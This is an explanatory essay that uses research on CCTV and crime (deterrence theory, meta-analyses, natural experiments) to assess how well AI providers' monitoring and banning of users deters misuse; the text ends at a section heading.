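# What research on CCTV and crime suggests about monitoring the misuse of AI

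## How is watching people supposed to deter them?

Companies that run AI models over the internet, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, can record and inspect what their users ask for. They do this partly to find people who want help with fraud, malicious software or planning an attack. They also hope that monitoring will deter others from trying, but this is much harder to establish, because someone who decides not to ask leaves no record in the logs.

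Criminologists have studied the same problem with cameras for some forty years. Closed-circuit television (CCTV) sends camera pictures to a control room or recorder instead of broadcasting them. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of systems in Britain at about 100 in 1990 and more than four million less than two decades later. Most of the money was spent before there was good evidence. For about a decade, CCTV took more than three quarters of the British Home Office's spending on crime prevention, according to *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008), while many of the early evaluations had no comparison area. Better studies since then show a modest average fall in crime, with a lot of variation between schemes. That variation is the most useful finding for monitoring AI misuse, but using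 it requires a theory of why a camera would deter anyone.

### The offender's calculation

The usual theory is rational choice. A person weighs what an offence would bring against what it would probably cost, and goes ahead if the balance is good enough. Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), write this as an inequality. In slightly lighter notation than theirs, a person offends if

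G − (d × r × S) − C > K

G is the gain from the crime, including any thrill as well as the loot. d, for detection, is the chance of being caught, and r, for response, is the chance that a sanction follows once someone has been caught. S is how bad the sanction would be for the offender, whether it comes from a court or from family and neighbours. C covers drawbacks unrelated to sanctions, such as a victim who fights back. K is the smallest net gain worth the trouble, which is higher for people with decent legal ways to earn a living.

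Rearranging gives (G − C − K) / (r × S) as the highest risk of detection that the person will tolerate. As an invented example, suppose the gain G is 100, C and K total 20, the sanction S is 400, and half of those caught receive it (r = 0.5). The tolerable risk is then 80/200, or 40 percent, and a camera that raises the risk of detection above that level prevents the offence. If only a quarter of those caught receive the sanction, the limit rises to 80 percent. If half receive it but the sanction is only 100, the limit is 160 percent, so the person would offend even if certain of being detected.

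A camera by itself affects detection (d), but people have to provide the response (r). *CCTV*, a technical report for a British youth charity (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023), describes English control rooms whose staff often had no direct line to the police. When these staff saw a crime, they could only ring the emergency number, where their calls got no priority.

This algebra looks more precise than it is. Potential offenders don't work through it, and Nagin and his co-authors doubt that anyone could estimate the parameters. By "rational" they mean only that people consciously weigh advantages and disadvantages, within the limits of the situation and their own temperament. The quantities are also those people's perceptions. A camera that nobody notices doesn't change d, however sharp its picture, while a dummy that people think is real raises it. Welsh and Farrington therefore distinguish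 the subjective probability of detection, which deters people, from the true probability, which cameras may also raise.

Researchers disagree about how closely the perceived risk of being caught follows the actual risk. *Toward a Theory of Police Effects* describes both positions. Nagin and colleagues hold that deploying more police and placing them better raises the actual chance of arrest, and that would-be offenders raise their estimates in response. Pickett and Roche (2016) question whether perceptions track reality in this way. This doubt matters more for an AI company than for a police force, because users cannot see the company's detection systems at all.

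### Why certainty counts for more than severity

The evidence that sanctions deter people is stronger for certainty than for severity. Taken literally, the inequality gives the two equal weight, because doubling either one doubles the product. But *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review written for economists, found that studies of police presence consistently show deterrent effects, whereas studies of lengthening already long prison sentences show a modest effect at most.

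Some of the studies behind that judgement compare offending under lighter and harsher penalties. *Deterrence*, a 2017 chapter by Nagin with the same title as the review, describes work by Lee and McCrary on Florida, where penalties jump on an offender's eighteenth birthday because cases move from juvenile to adult courts. They looked for a drop in offending at that birthday and found none distinguishable from zero. Hjalmarsson found that young American men noticed the change, on average putting their chance of jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but there was no convincing sign that they behaved differently. California's "three strikes" law, which set a sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious conviction, had a larger effect. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one, but the cost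 of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

Catching people may matter more than punishing them severely because much of the harm to an offender comes with the arrest, when family, friends and employers find out, whatever sentence follows. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice, gives another explanation, which is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, so changing those penalties does little to deter them. The first explanation is a reason for caution in applying the finding about certainty to AI, because someone whose account is closed loses no standing with others if nobody else hears of it.

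Nagin adds two qualifications that people who quote the finding often omit. First, the evidence for certainty is almost entirely about the chance of apprehension; there is no comparable evidence for the chance of conviction after arrest, or of prison after conviction. Second, apprehension has to lead to something unpleasant. In a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court fines, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail worked very well, and the researchers, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, called the result "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. The consequence can be small, but it has to be bad enough to matter to the offender.

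### Guardians and catchers

Nagin and colleagues distinguish two roles that police play. Police act as apprehension agents when they look for the offender after a crime, and as sentinels, or guardians, when their presence discourages someone from committing one. They think most of the deterrence from policing comes from the guardian role. Someone who expects to be stopped partway through a crime would lose the gain and still risk punishment, which helps explain why the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

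The evidence is reasonably consistent with the idea that a guardian's presence deters crime. Sherman and Weisburd increased police patrols at randomly chosen crime hot spots in Minneapolis, doubling them on average, and total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent relative to the other hot spots. By contrast, research on faster response to emergency calls found no improvement in catching offenders, who have mostly left by the time anyone calls. After the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crime rose sharply, but crimes like fraud were less affected. Much AI misuse looks more like fraud than robbery, so the guardian effect may be weakest where an AI company would want it.

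The number of arrests, or of closed accounts, cannot alone show how well monitoring deters people. Nagin, Solow and Lum show why with a worked example. Suppose that criminal opportunities differ in their risk of apprehension, with the safe ones scarcer, and that offenders take every opportunity with a risk below 40 percent. On the paper's assumptions, offenders take 6.4 percent of all opportunities, and the police solve 30 percent of the resulting crimes. Now suppose that guardians make every opportunity with a risk between 30 and 40 percent too dangerous to attempt. Crime falls by more than half, and the share of crimes solved also falls, to 22.5 percent, because the remaining crimes are the hardest to solve. Conversely, a measure that raises the risk but keeps it below the offenders' limit produces more arrests without reducing crime. An AI provider that bans more accounts this year than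 last may be deterring more people or fewer, or may have had more misusers to begin with.

### Four ways to cut offending

People often stretch the word "deterrence" over every good effect of surveillance, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

Deterrence means that people refrain because they expect to be caught and to suffer for it. Interruption means that someone notices the act in progress and stops it, as when a camera operator sends a guard or an AI model refuses a request. Incapacitation removes the ability to offend, as prison does and as closing an account does less thoroughly. A recording can also serve as evidence in a later case. Only deterrence works on people whom nobody has caught, because the other three depend on detecting an offender, or at least an attempt.

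In practice, these mechanisms reinforce one another. If a model reliably refuses a certain kind of request and people know it, they expect to gain nothing by asking, so interruption also deters. A conviction that rests on video may persuade others that cameras matter. But punishment does not reliably deter the person punished. Nagin and two co-authors reviewed research on reoffending and concluded that, compared with milder penalties, prison either has no effect on later crime or slightly increases it. So if misuse drops after a provider closes a batch of accounts, the whole drop could be due to incapacitation, with every other user as willing to misuse the model as before.

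Offenders may also move their crimes elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Welsh and Farrington list six forms of displacement: a change of time, method, victim, place, type of crime, or perpetrator, when a new offender takes the place of another. For AI, one can add a change of service. Sometimes offending instead falls beyond the area that a measure covers, perhaps because people do not know where the cameras stop. This is called diffusion of benefits. To distinguish spatial displacement from diffusion, a study needs at least an area with cameras, an adjacent area, and a control area further away. If crime falls in the area with cameras, rises in the adjacent area and holds steady in the control area, displacement is the likely explanation. Diffusion is likely if crime falls in both the camera area and the adjacent area but not in the control area.

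### How an AI provider watches

Researchers proposed this kind of scrutiny for AI services before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 Javadi, Norval and colleagues, in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, suggested looking for "misuse indicators", patterns of use that merit a closer look. Their example was a customer who submits a great many different faces to a face-analysis service over time and may be running a surveillance operation.

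Monitoring today starts with the model, which its maker trains to refuse certain requests. Companies also run classifiers, programs that score a request or an answer for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists them together with blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files with those of known illegal material. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude and run during the conversation. When one of them flags something, the company can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

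Some misuse shows only when someone compares many interactions, which requires stored logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, gives this as the reason the company began keeping data for 30 days with its Claude Fable 5 model. Providers deliberately leave some use out of their logs. Many businesses reach a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends it requests, and some have confidentiality duties that rule out storage by the provider. OpenAI excludes the content of approved API customers from its abuse-monitoring logs. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, from August 2026, previewed automated checks across interactions that would still keep this content out of those logs. Anthropic's approach is to let such customers hold the logs themselves, with the automated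 flags going to their own staff.

After the automated checks, people review the activity. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, along with the account's behaviour over time, and decide whether it breaks the rules. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators try to establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to update the classifiers and sometimes publish them.

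Sanctions range from a warning to the loss of the account, and OpenAI lets people appeal. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending anyone. Referral to the police is rarer. OpenAI notifies them when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025) otherwise allows it to hand over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that American law permits such emergency disclosures but does not clearly require AI providers to make them.

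Detecting misuse does not ensure that the response will stop the user. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review without telling the police. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the account's holder had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning at the time of the ban, but that it would now refer such an account under its revised criteria. Nobody can know whether a referral would have changed what happened. The ban also did not keep the person off the service. The letter disclosed that the same person had used a second account, which OpenAI found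 only after the person's name became public.

### From the street to the chat window

The parts of a camera scheme have rough counterparts in an AI service.

| On the street | In an AI service | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Classifier | Raises the chance of detection |
| Recorder | Stored logs | Allows a later look |
| Control-room operator | Investigator | Judges what the signal means |
| Patrol | Ban | Supplies the response |
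| Warning sign | Warning banner | Tells people about the risk |

The analogy needs to be tested against each row of the table. A classifier can score every request, while a CCTV operator watches only a few of many screens, so the actual chance of detection could be far higher online. The perceived chance may not be, because users don't see a camera. A refusal has no good equivalent in the table. It resembles a lock more than a camera, because it can stop an attempt even if no one looks at the log.

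The comparison between a police patrol and a ban is probably the weakest. A police officer can stop the act, take the offender away and start a process that the neighbours hear about. A ban is more like exclusion from a shop, and de Mello Barreto notes that a banned user can move to another model. If the user loses little by moving, the sanction term in the inequality is close to zero. Better classifiers would then catch more of that user's misuse without deterring it, even if they made detection certain.

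## How much do cameras reduce crime overall?

The largest pooled review found that crime fell by about 12 percent on average. Earlier reviews had found falls of 4 percent and then 16 percent, and some of the more careful recent studies found falls of about a quarter on city streets. The estimates differ partly because the reviewers counted different schemes. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because towns rarely choose their camera sites at random, which is a problem for nearly every evaluation.

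### Measuring a single scheme

An evaluation usually comes down to four numbers: the crimes in the camera area before and after installation, and the crimes in a control area over the same two periods. Welsh and Farrington combine them into a relative effect size:

relative effect size = (a × d) / (b × c)

Here a and b are the numbers of crimes in the camera area before and after, and c and d are the same numbers for the control area. Suppose that crime falls from 200 to 160 in the camera area and from 200 to 182.4 in the control area. Without cameras, crime in the first area would presumably have fallen to 182.4 too. The relative effect size is 182.4/160, or 1.14, and the 160 crimes are about 12 percent fewer than expected. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cameras made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the camera area did worse than the control area.

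Comparison with a control area can greatly change the estimated effect of cameras. In the London borough of Sutton, vehicle crime fell by 57 percent in three car parks after cameras went in. It also fell by 36 percent in the rest of the local police sector, so the fall relative to that control area was only about a third.

Even with a good control area, an evaluation of one scheme rarely gives a clear answer, because crime counts go up and down by chance. The usual formula estimates the variance of the logarithm of the ratio as 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d. Welsh and Farrington enlarge each term because crime counts vary more than pure chance would make them. With their formula, the 95 percent confidence interval for the invented scheme runs from about 0.82 to 1.59, or anything from 23 percent more crime than expected to 37 percent less. The areas in their review had about 760 crimes on average.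 With four counts of that size, a scheme would have to cut crime by about 17 percent before an evaluator could tell the effect from chance. So an evaluation that found no effect may have been too small to detect one of ordinary size.

### From 4 percent to 16 to 12

Reviewers get around this by pooling. A meta-analysis is a weighted average of many evaluations, in which the more precise ones count for more.

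The first large attempt to measure the overall effect was *Crime prevention effects of closed circuit television* (Welsh and Farrington, 2002), written for the British Home Office. It examined 46 evaluations and rejected 24, mostly because they had no comparable control area. Of the remaining 22, 18 had usable numbers. Their pooled ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.06), which means about 4 percent less crime. Nine of the 18 found a benefit, all of them in Britain, and none of the five North American ones did. The rejected evaluations had more favourable results than the accepted ones.

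Welsh and Farrington's 2008 review pooled 41 evaluations, and the ratio rose to 1.19, or 16 percent less crime. Fifteen evaluations showed a clear reduction in crime relative to the control area, three showed a clear increase, and 23 showed no clear effect. Much of the average effect came from six car-park schemes, where crime fell by about half relative to the controls. In the twenty town-centre schemes, the fall was 7 percent, which could have been due to chance.

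The average effect was about four times as large in the 2008 review as in the 2002 review, but cameras had probably not improved that much. The later review had more than twice as many evaluations, and the averaging method seems to have changed too. In 2008 the reviewers used a random-effects model wherever results varied widely. This kind of model assumes that the true effect differs from scheme to scheme, and it gives small studies more weight. The 2002 confidence interval is very narrow for such varied results, which suggests that a few large evaluations had most of the weight in that average.

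The 16 percent figure also looks better confirmed than it is, because the same body of evidence was published three times. *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018) mentions a 2007 version of the review for the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, with 44 evaluations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's list of reviews, *Systematic Reviews of Video Surveillance in Public Places*, includes a 2009 journal article with 44 evaluations and the same 16 percent.

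The Swedish council then paid for an update, published as the 2018 report and, a year later, as the journal article by Piza and colleagues that most people now cite. The report covered 80 evaluations, and 76 went into the average. Gaffney and colleagues' report for the youth charity gives the pooled ratio as 1.14, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.22, which corresponds to 7 to 18 percent less crime. Thirty-four of the evaluations were British and 24 were American. On average they followed a scheme for about seventeen months, though some stopped after two months.

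| Review | Evaluations pooled | Relative effect size | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh and Farrington, 2002 | 18 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Welsh and Farrington, 2008 | 41 | 1.19 | 16% |
| Piza and colleagues, 2019 | 76 | 1.14 | 12% |

Many of these schemes combined cameras with other measures, such as better lighting or guards. For the 36 evaluations of cameras alone, Gaffney and colleagues report a ratio of 1.08, or about 8 percent less crime, with an interval that just includes no effect.

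No later pooled estimate seems to have replaced the 2019 one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists a 2020 review by the same four researchers, but that review also covers 76 evaluations and focuses on who operates the cameras. The 2019 article's search for studies ended in 2017, so the standard average includes no cameras evaluated in the past nine years.

### Why the 2019 result also appears as 10 or 13 percent

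People quote the 2019 result in at least three ways, which differ only in arithmetic. A ratio of 1.14 means a 12.3 percent reduction in crime (1 − 1/1.14). The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a guide for British police, gives 13 percent, as does a 2018 trade-press report, Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. The most likely reason is rounding. An exact ratio of 1.144 would be printed as 1.14 but gives 12.6 percent, which rounds to 13.

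The 10 percent figure comes from Gaffney and colleagues, who treated the ratio as if it were an odds ratio (odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't). They converted 1.14 into a standardised effect size of 0.072, then converted that into 10.1 percent by assuming a total number of crimes and a base rate. Unless the outcome is rare, an odds ratio gives a smaller percentage change than a ratio of rates of the same size.

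This conversion doesn't fit the data very well. An area has a count of its crimes but no count of crimes that didn't happen, so the base rate has to be an assumption. Welsh and Farrington say the relative effect size can be read as a ratio of rates, and on that reading 12 percent is the right figure. The 10 percent figure comes from the same result, so it isn't a more cautious finding.

### What the average says about the next scheme

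The 76 results differ from one another much more than chance would explain. I-squared measures the share of the variation between results that chance within the individual studies can't account for. It is calculated from Q, the sum of the results' squared distances from the average, weighted by precision. If every scheme had the same true effect, Q would be close to the number of studies minus one. Welsh and Farrington's 2008 review had 41 studies and a Q of 389.5, so I-squared was (389.5 − 40)/389.5, or about 90 percent. Gaffney and colleagues report 86.4 percent for the 2019 review.

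The interval of 1.07 to 1.22 describes only the uncertainty about the average, not the range in which a new scheme will probably fall. It would keep shrinking as evaluations accumulated, even if schemes stayed as varied as ever. As a rough calculation, if the 76 evaluations were equally precise, the published figures would imply that about 95 percent of schemes have true ratios between 0.66 and 1.96. Their effects would range from about 50 percent more crime than expected to about 50 percent less, and around three schemes in ten would have no benefit.

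The bad end of that range is probably too pessimistic. According to the College of Policing, only three of the 76 evaluations found a statistically significant increase in crime, and chance alone would produce about two in that many studies. Some of the variation must also come from differing flaws in the evaluations rather than from the cameras. Still, a town that installs cameras has very little reason to expect a reduction of 12 percent in particular. It would do better to look at whichever of the 76 schemes most resemble its own. The same goes for an AI provider that wants a forecast from this literature, since the average combines car parks with housing estates, and monitored cameras with unmonitored ones.

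### How good is the 2019 review?

Outside appraisers disagree about the quality of the review by Piza and colleagues. Gaffney and colleagues rated it "low" using a modified version of AMSTAR 2, a standard checklist for judging systematic reviews. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which maintains maps of evidence for policymakers, also rates confidence in it as "Low". But the McMaster Health Forum in Canada scored it 8 out of 11 on a version of AMSTAR, and the College of Policing calls the quality of the evidence on the overall effect "very strong".

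These ratings cover the reviewers' methods and reporting, not whether cameras work. Gaffney and colleagues praise the literature search as thorough, but note that the reviewers don't report whether two people screened the studies independently and don't include a statement about conflicts of interest. More seriously, the article has no table describing the included evaluations and, apart from a check for publication bias (the tendency for favourable results to be published more often), no assessment of how biased each evaluation might be. The average also mixes randomised and non-randomised studies without showing how many of each went into it, so readers can't tell whether it would still be 12 percent if it included only the best studies.

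That omission matters because, in this field, weaker designs tend to give more favourable results. Welsh and Farrington found this in 2002, and Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, cites two broader reviews with the same pattern, one of them on surveillance of public areas. In research on policing crime hot spots, however, randomised experiments showed the strongest effects. So the quality rating is a reason to trust the 12 percent less, but we can't infer from it whether the true figure is higher or lower.

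### Cameras go where the crime is

The main risk of bias in these evaluations comes from how camera sites are chosen. Towns put cameras where crime is high or rising, and the causes of that crime persist after installation. Economists call this endogeneity, meaning that the factors that determine where cameras go also affect crime. It can make cameras look more or less effective than they are.

Cameras can appear to reduce crime even when they have no effect, because an extreme year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose an area usually has about 200 burglaries a year but has 230 one year by bad luck, and the council responds to residents' complaints by installing cameras. The next year it has 200 again, as it would have without them. If the control area stays at 200 throughout, the relative effect size is (230 × 200)/(200 × 200),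 or 1.15, which is as large as the average in the 2019 review. Evaluators can address regression to the mean by looking at many years of data from before the installation, but Welsh and Farrington found in both their reviews that few had tried to allow for it.

Now suppose the bad year was the start of a real rise, perhaps because a drug market had moved in. Without cameras, crime would have gone from 200 to 228. The cameras prevent 12 percent of those 228 crimes, so the count stays at 200. The control area, with no drug market, also stays at 200, so the relative effect size is exactly 1, which wrongly suggests that the cameras had no effect.

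A well-matched control area would make both errors visible, but such areas are hard to find. Alexandrie describes a study of 13 British projects by Gill and Spriggs, who acknowledged this difficulty. Police-recorded crime fell noticeably in six of the projects, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and Gill and Spriggs thought something other than the cameras might explain one of those.

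Cameras can also change how much crime the police hear about. After thirty cameras were installed in the centre of Cambridge, recorded crime there fell by 14 percent over eleven months, but it fell by 27 percent in a shopping area without cameras. Judged by police figures, the cameras made things worse. But interviewers had also asked people in both places whether anyone had insulted, threatened, attacked or mugged them in the past year. The share who said yes rose by three percentage points in both, from 26 to 29 percent in the centre and from 11 to 14 percent in the shopping area, so the cameras had apparently made no difference to victims. Farrington and his co-authors concluded that the cameras may have increased the reporting or recording of crime. Another British study found more violence in police records after cameras were installed, but fewer injured people in hospital emergency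 departments.

AI providers have all of these problems. A company that adds a classifier after an unusually bad month for fraud will probably see a better month next, whether or not the classifier works. Its counts of detected misuse and banned accounts can rise while actual misuse falls. The company also has no equivalent of the Cambridge interviews unless somebody measures the harm outside its logs.

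### Seven studies with a fairer comparison

Studies can avoid selection bias if the location or timing of the cameras is unrelated to crime. Alexandrie, then research director at a Swedish organisation whose name means "Security for Business and Society", found seven such studies. In two of them, researchers assigned the cameras at random. The other five were natural experiments, in which an administrative accident had a similar effect. For example, some Stockholm subway stations got their cameras later than others because their permits took longer to process. The delay had nothing to do with crime, so the stations still waiting were a fair comparison for those that already had cameras.

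Some effects were larger than the pooled reviews suggest. Total crime fell by 28 percent at 277 street sites in Montevideo, by 24 percent at 587 street sites in Medellín, and by 25 percent at subway stations in central Stockholm. Property crime fell by about 30 percent at 19 street sites in San Francisco. But cameras had no significant effect at Stockholm's suburban stations, or in a randomised experiment with 100 commuter car parks in Washington.

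The other two studies each counted a single kind of misconduct. In Swedish football stadiums, cameras cut incidents of spectators throwing things onto the pitch by about 65 percent, according to referees' reports. In a randomised experiment with 25 American shops, theft of razor blades fell by 73 percent in shops with cameras in the aisles, though stock-counting errors may explain why that figure is so large. With so few shops, the groups may also have differed by chance from the start. Welsh and Farrington had suggested a rule of thumb of at least 50 units in each group.

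The seven studies differ most from the pooled reviews on town centres and public transport, where Welsh and Farrington had found no significant average effect in 2008. Alexandrie offers several explanations. The older evaluations may have underestimated the effect because cameras went to places where crime was rising, as in the drug-market example. Most of the pooled evidence was British, whereas none of the seven studies was. Digital cameras also gave sharper pictures than the analogue systems in the older evaluations. Finally, the cameras in Montevideo, Medellín and Stockholm worked together with police patrols or guards who could respond quickly, which many older schemes lacked.

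The results may also differ because the street studies measured crime at particular camera sites, while many older evaluations measured it across a whole town centre that the cameras only partly covered. If a camera affects crime only within its view, its effect will look smaller when the count includes streets outside that view. Welsh and Farrington report that schemes with more complete coverage did better in the British national evaluation, which fits this explanation.

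In car parks the disagreement is reversed. The pooled reviews found their largest effects there, but the Washington experiment found none. Alexandrie suggests that the lack of live monitoring linked to patrols could explain the difference, but also that the older car-park studies may have exaggerated the effect because of regression to the mean or other measures introduced at the same time. If they did, car parks, which raised the 2008 average the most, are also among the settings where it is least reliable.

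There are only seven studies, and their results are less solid than the percentages make them look. The Stockholm result was significant at the 5 percent level under some statistical models but only at the 10 percent level under others, and total crime across all 100 stations did not change significantly. In Montevideo, crime elsewhere in the city rose enough to cancel the whole reduction. Alexandrie also set the detailed rules for including studies after starting the search and considered only work in English, though neither choice could have changed the findings much.

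A newer summary, *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime* (Priks, 2024), concludes that cameras in urban settings reduce crime, especially theft, by 20 to 25 percent. This isn't independent confirmation, because Priks carried out the Stockholm subway and football studies, and Alexandrie had consulted Priks about which studies to include. Priks also describes the Stockholm result as a 20 to 25 percent fall in the subway, while Alexandrie limits it to stations in the city centre.

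A fall in crime of about a quarter is still a reasonable estimate for a busy street with good camera coverage and police nearby, and it is better supported than the older town-centre average of 7 percent. For a scheme whose details are unknown, 12 percent remains the better guess. In either case, the scheme may have no effect.

### Whole cities in China

Studies of streets and stations can miss crime that moves a few blocks away. Comparing whole cities can avoid this problem, but it makes selection even harder to rule out, because no one distributes cameras among cities at random. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, tried to solve the selection problem for China, using data from 2014 to 2019, when the country was installing cameras on a massive scale.

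The researchers used an instrument, which is something that changes how many cameras a city has without otherwise affecting its crime. Their instrument was whether the city had camera manufacturers before the expansion. Cities that did tended to put up more cameras, presumably because cameras were easier to buy there or because officials liked to support local firms. This let the researchers set aside the cameras that a city had bought because of its crime problem and test whether the additional cameras that came with local industry were associated with less crime.

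Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks, and the effect was stronger for crimes that happen in public view, as one would expect if the cameras were responsible. People in those cities also felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours. Ma and colleagues put the cost of preventing one crime at about $6,373, which they call highly cost-effective. An earlier draft, *Keeping an Eye on the Villain* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), put it at $5,922. Either figure would be low for preventing a serious assault but far too high for preventing a bicycle theft. The cost per crime also can't be compared directly with the 12 percent from the pooled reviews, because it depends on the price of cameras and on how much crime there was to begin with.

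The assumption about the manufacturers is the weak point, because a city with an electronics industry may also have had more new jobs or a richer local government, and either could reduce crime without any cameras. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but no test can rule out every other connection between the factories and the crime rate. The result also comes from cities that were adding thousands of cameras under one national system of policing, so it is weak evidence of what a few dozen cameras would do in an English town centre.

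## In which places and against which crimes did cameras work?

Cameras have worked best in car parks and against theft, and worst in town centres and against violence. If this is because cameras work against crimes that people plan, an AI provider might expect monitoring to deter fraudsters. But if the car-park results came from the fences and guards added along with the cameras, they are poor evidence that any kind of monitoring works.

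### Results by place and by offence

The 2019 review by Piza and colleagues found an average fall in crime of 12 percent across five main settings. The College of Policing reports the results for each setting.

| Setting | Evaluations | Average change in crime | Evaluations with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% less | 5 |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% less | 5 |
| City and town centres | 33 | No significant change | 7 |
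| Public housing | 10 | No significant change | 2 |
| Public transport | 4 | No significant change | 0 |

The car-park ratio is 1.59, but Gaffney and colleagues give an interval of 1.05 to 2.39, so the true average reduction in crime could be anywhere from 5 to 58 percent. The gap between the car-park and residential figures could therefore be due to chance, even if the residential figure were exact. Car parks are probably the better setting, since a larger share of the evaluations there found a clear fall in crime, but eight evaluations are too few to estimate how much better.

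The review's three significant increases in crime all seem to have been in town centres. The reviewers thought they might have found no clear effect in public transport because there were few evaluations.

Gaffney and colleagues also give the ratios for each type of offence.

| Offence | Evaluations | Relative effect size | Interval | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 | 1.01 to 1.55 | 20% less |
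| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.34 | 14% less |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.32 | 14% less |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.16 | Not significant |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 | Not significant |

Drug crime shows the largest fall, but it would be a weak basis for a forecast.

That figure rests on only six evaluations. The police also mostly learn of drug offences by looking for them, so a lower count can mean less dealing or less searching. Two of the natural experiments that Alexandrie reviewed reported drug crime separately, one in San Francisco and one at Stockholm's central subway stations, and neither found a significant change.

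The table also makes the contrast between property crime and violent crime look sharper than it is. The effect on property crime (1.16) is statistically significant and the effect on violent crime (1.05) is not, but the difference between them is small enough to be chance.

### A randomised trial in car parks

The most direct test of cameras in car parks found no benefit. La Vigne and Lowry (2011), in *Evaluation of Camera Use to Prevent Crime in Commuter Parking Facilities*, sorted 50 car parks on the Washington Metro into 25 pairs, matched on such things as size and the crime rate nearby. They then chose one car park from each pair at random to get cameras. (Alexandrie's figure of 100 car parks seems to come from an error in the trial's summary, which speaks of 50 pairs.)

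The 25 chosen car parks had 21 car crimes a month between them in the year before the cameras were installed and 24 a month in the year after. In the control car parks, the monthly figure rose from 28.4 to 32.5. Car crime rose by about 14 percent in both groups, so the relative effect size was 1.00.

These cameras were very different from ordinary CCTV. Each car park was meant to have one working camera and two dummies at its exits. The working camera took still pictures of vehicles as they left, and signs told drivers that it was recording their number plates and exit times. Nobody could watch the pictures from a control room. Officers had to download them at the car park from a recorder that held two days of pictures. The transit police had disbanded their car-theft unit shortly before, and La Vigne and Lowry could not establish that anyone used the pictures in an investigation. Even a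 good picture had limited value, because the plate on a stolen car identifies its owner rather than the thief, and someone who breaks into a car can leave on foot.

The trial was also small. La Vigne and Lowry designed it to detect a 55 percent fall in crime, because earlier car-park projects had reported falls of 50 percent or more. The usual formula, applied to their counts, gives an interval of roughly 0.80 to 1.25, and the real uncertainty is larger, so a 20 percent fall remains possible. At stations with several car parks, police records did not show which one each crime happened in, so the researchers divided the crimes according to each car park's past share. This would hide part of any real effect.

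A modest effect could still have been worthwhile. La Vigne and Lowry estimated that the system would have paid for itself by preventing 12 car thefts, about a fifth of a year's completed thefts in the car parks with cameras. A fall of that size could easily have gone undetected. The trial is decent evidence that signs and a few unwatched cameras don't halve car crime, but it can't show what a better system would do.

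### Cameras as one measure among several

A 55 percent fall seemed realistic because of earlier projects, most of which combined several measures. In Charlotte, North Carolina, thefts from cars fell by 53 percent after a project added bicycle patrols, CCTV, access control and more passers-by. At Newark airport, car thefts fell by 63 percent with access control alone. La Vigne and Lowry list these reductions without comparison figures, so some may be too high. The Newark result still suggests that barriers can greatly reduce car theft without cameras.

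Piza and colleagues compared evaluations by how many other measures were used alongside the cameras. The ratio was 1.08 for cameras alone (interval 0.99 to 1.18, 36 evaluations) and 1.08 with one other measure (0.98 to 1.18, 26 evaluations). With several other measures it was 1.51 (1.22 to 1.88, 14 evaluations), or about 34 percent less crime. The difference between 1.51 and 1.08 is too large to attribute to chance.

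One extra measure adds nothing while several add a lot, perhaps because lighting, fences and guards only work well together. But 12 of the 14 evaluations of schemes with several measures were British, according to the counts in Gaffney and colleagues' report, and British schemes did better in general, with a ratio of 1.26 (1.12 to 1.41). The combined measures may be why British schemes did better, or they may only look effective because of something else about Britain. A town that pays for fences, lights and guards may also be doing other things to prevent crime that no evaluator recorded.

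A more basic limitation is that every scheme in the comparison had cameras. The comparison can show that cameras with several other measures worked better than cameras alone, but the other measures might have worked just as well without cameras. An AI provider that introduces a new classifier, stricter refusals and identity checks in the same month will also struggle to tell which of them reduced misuse.

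### What went wrong in thirteen English projects

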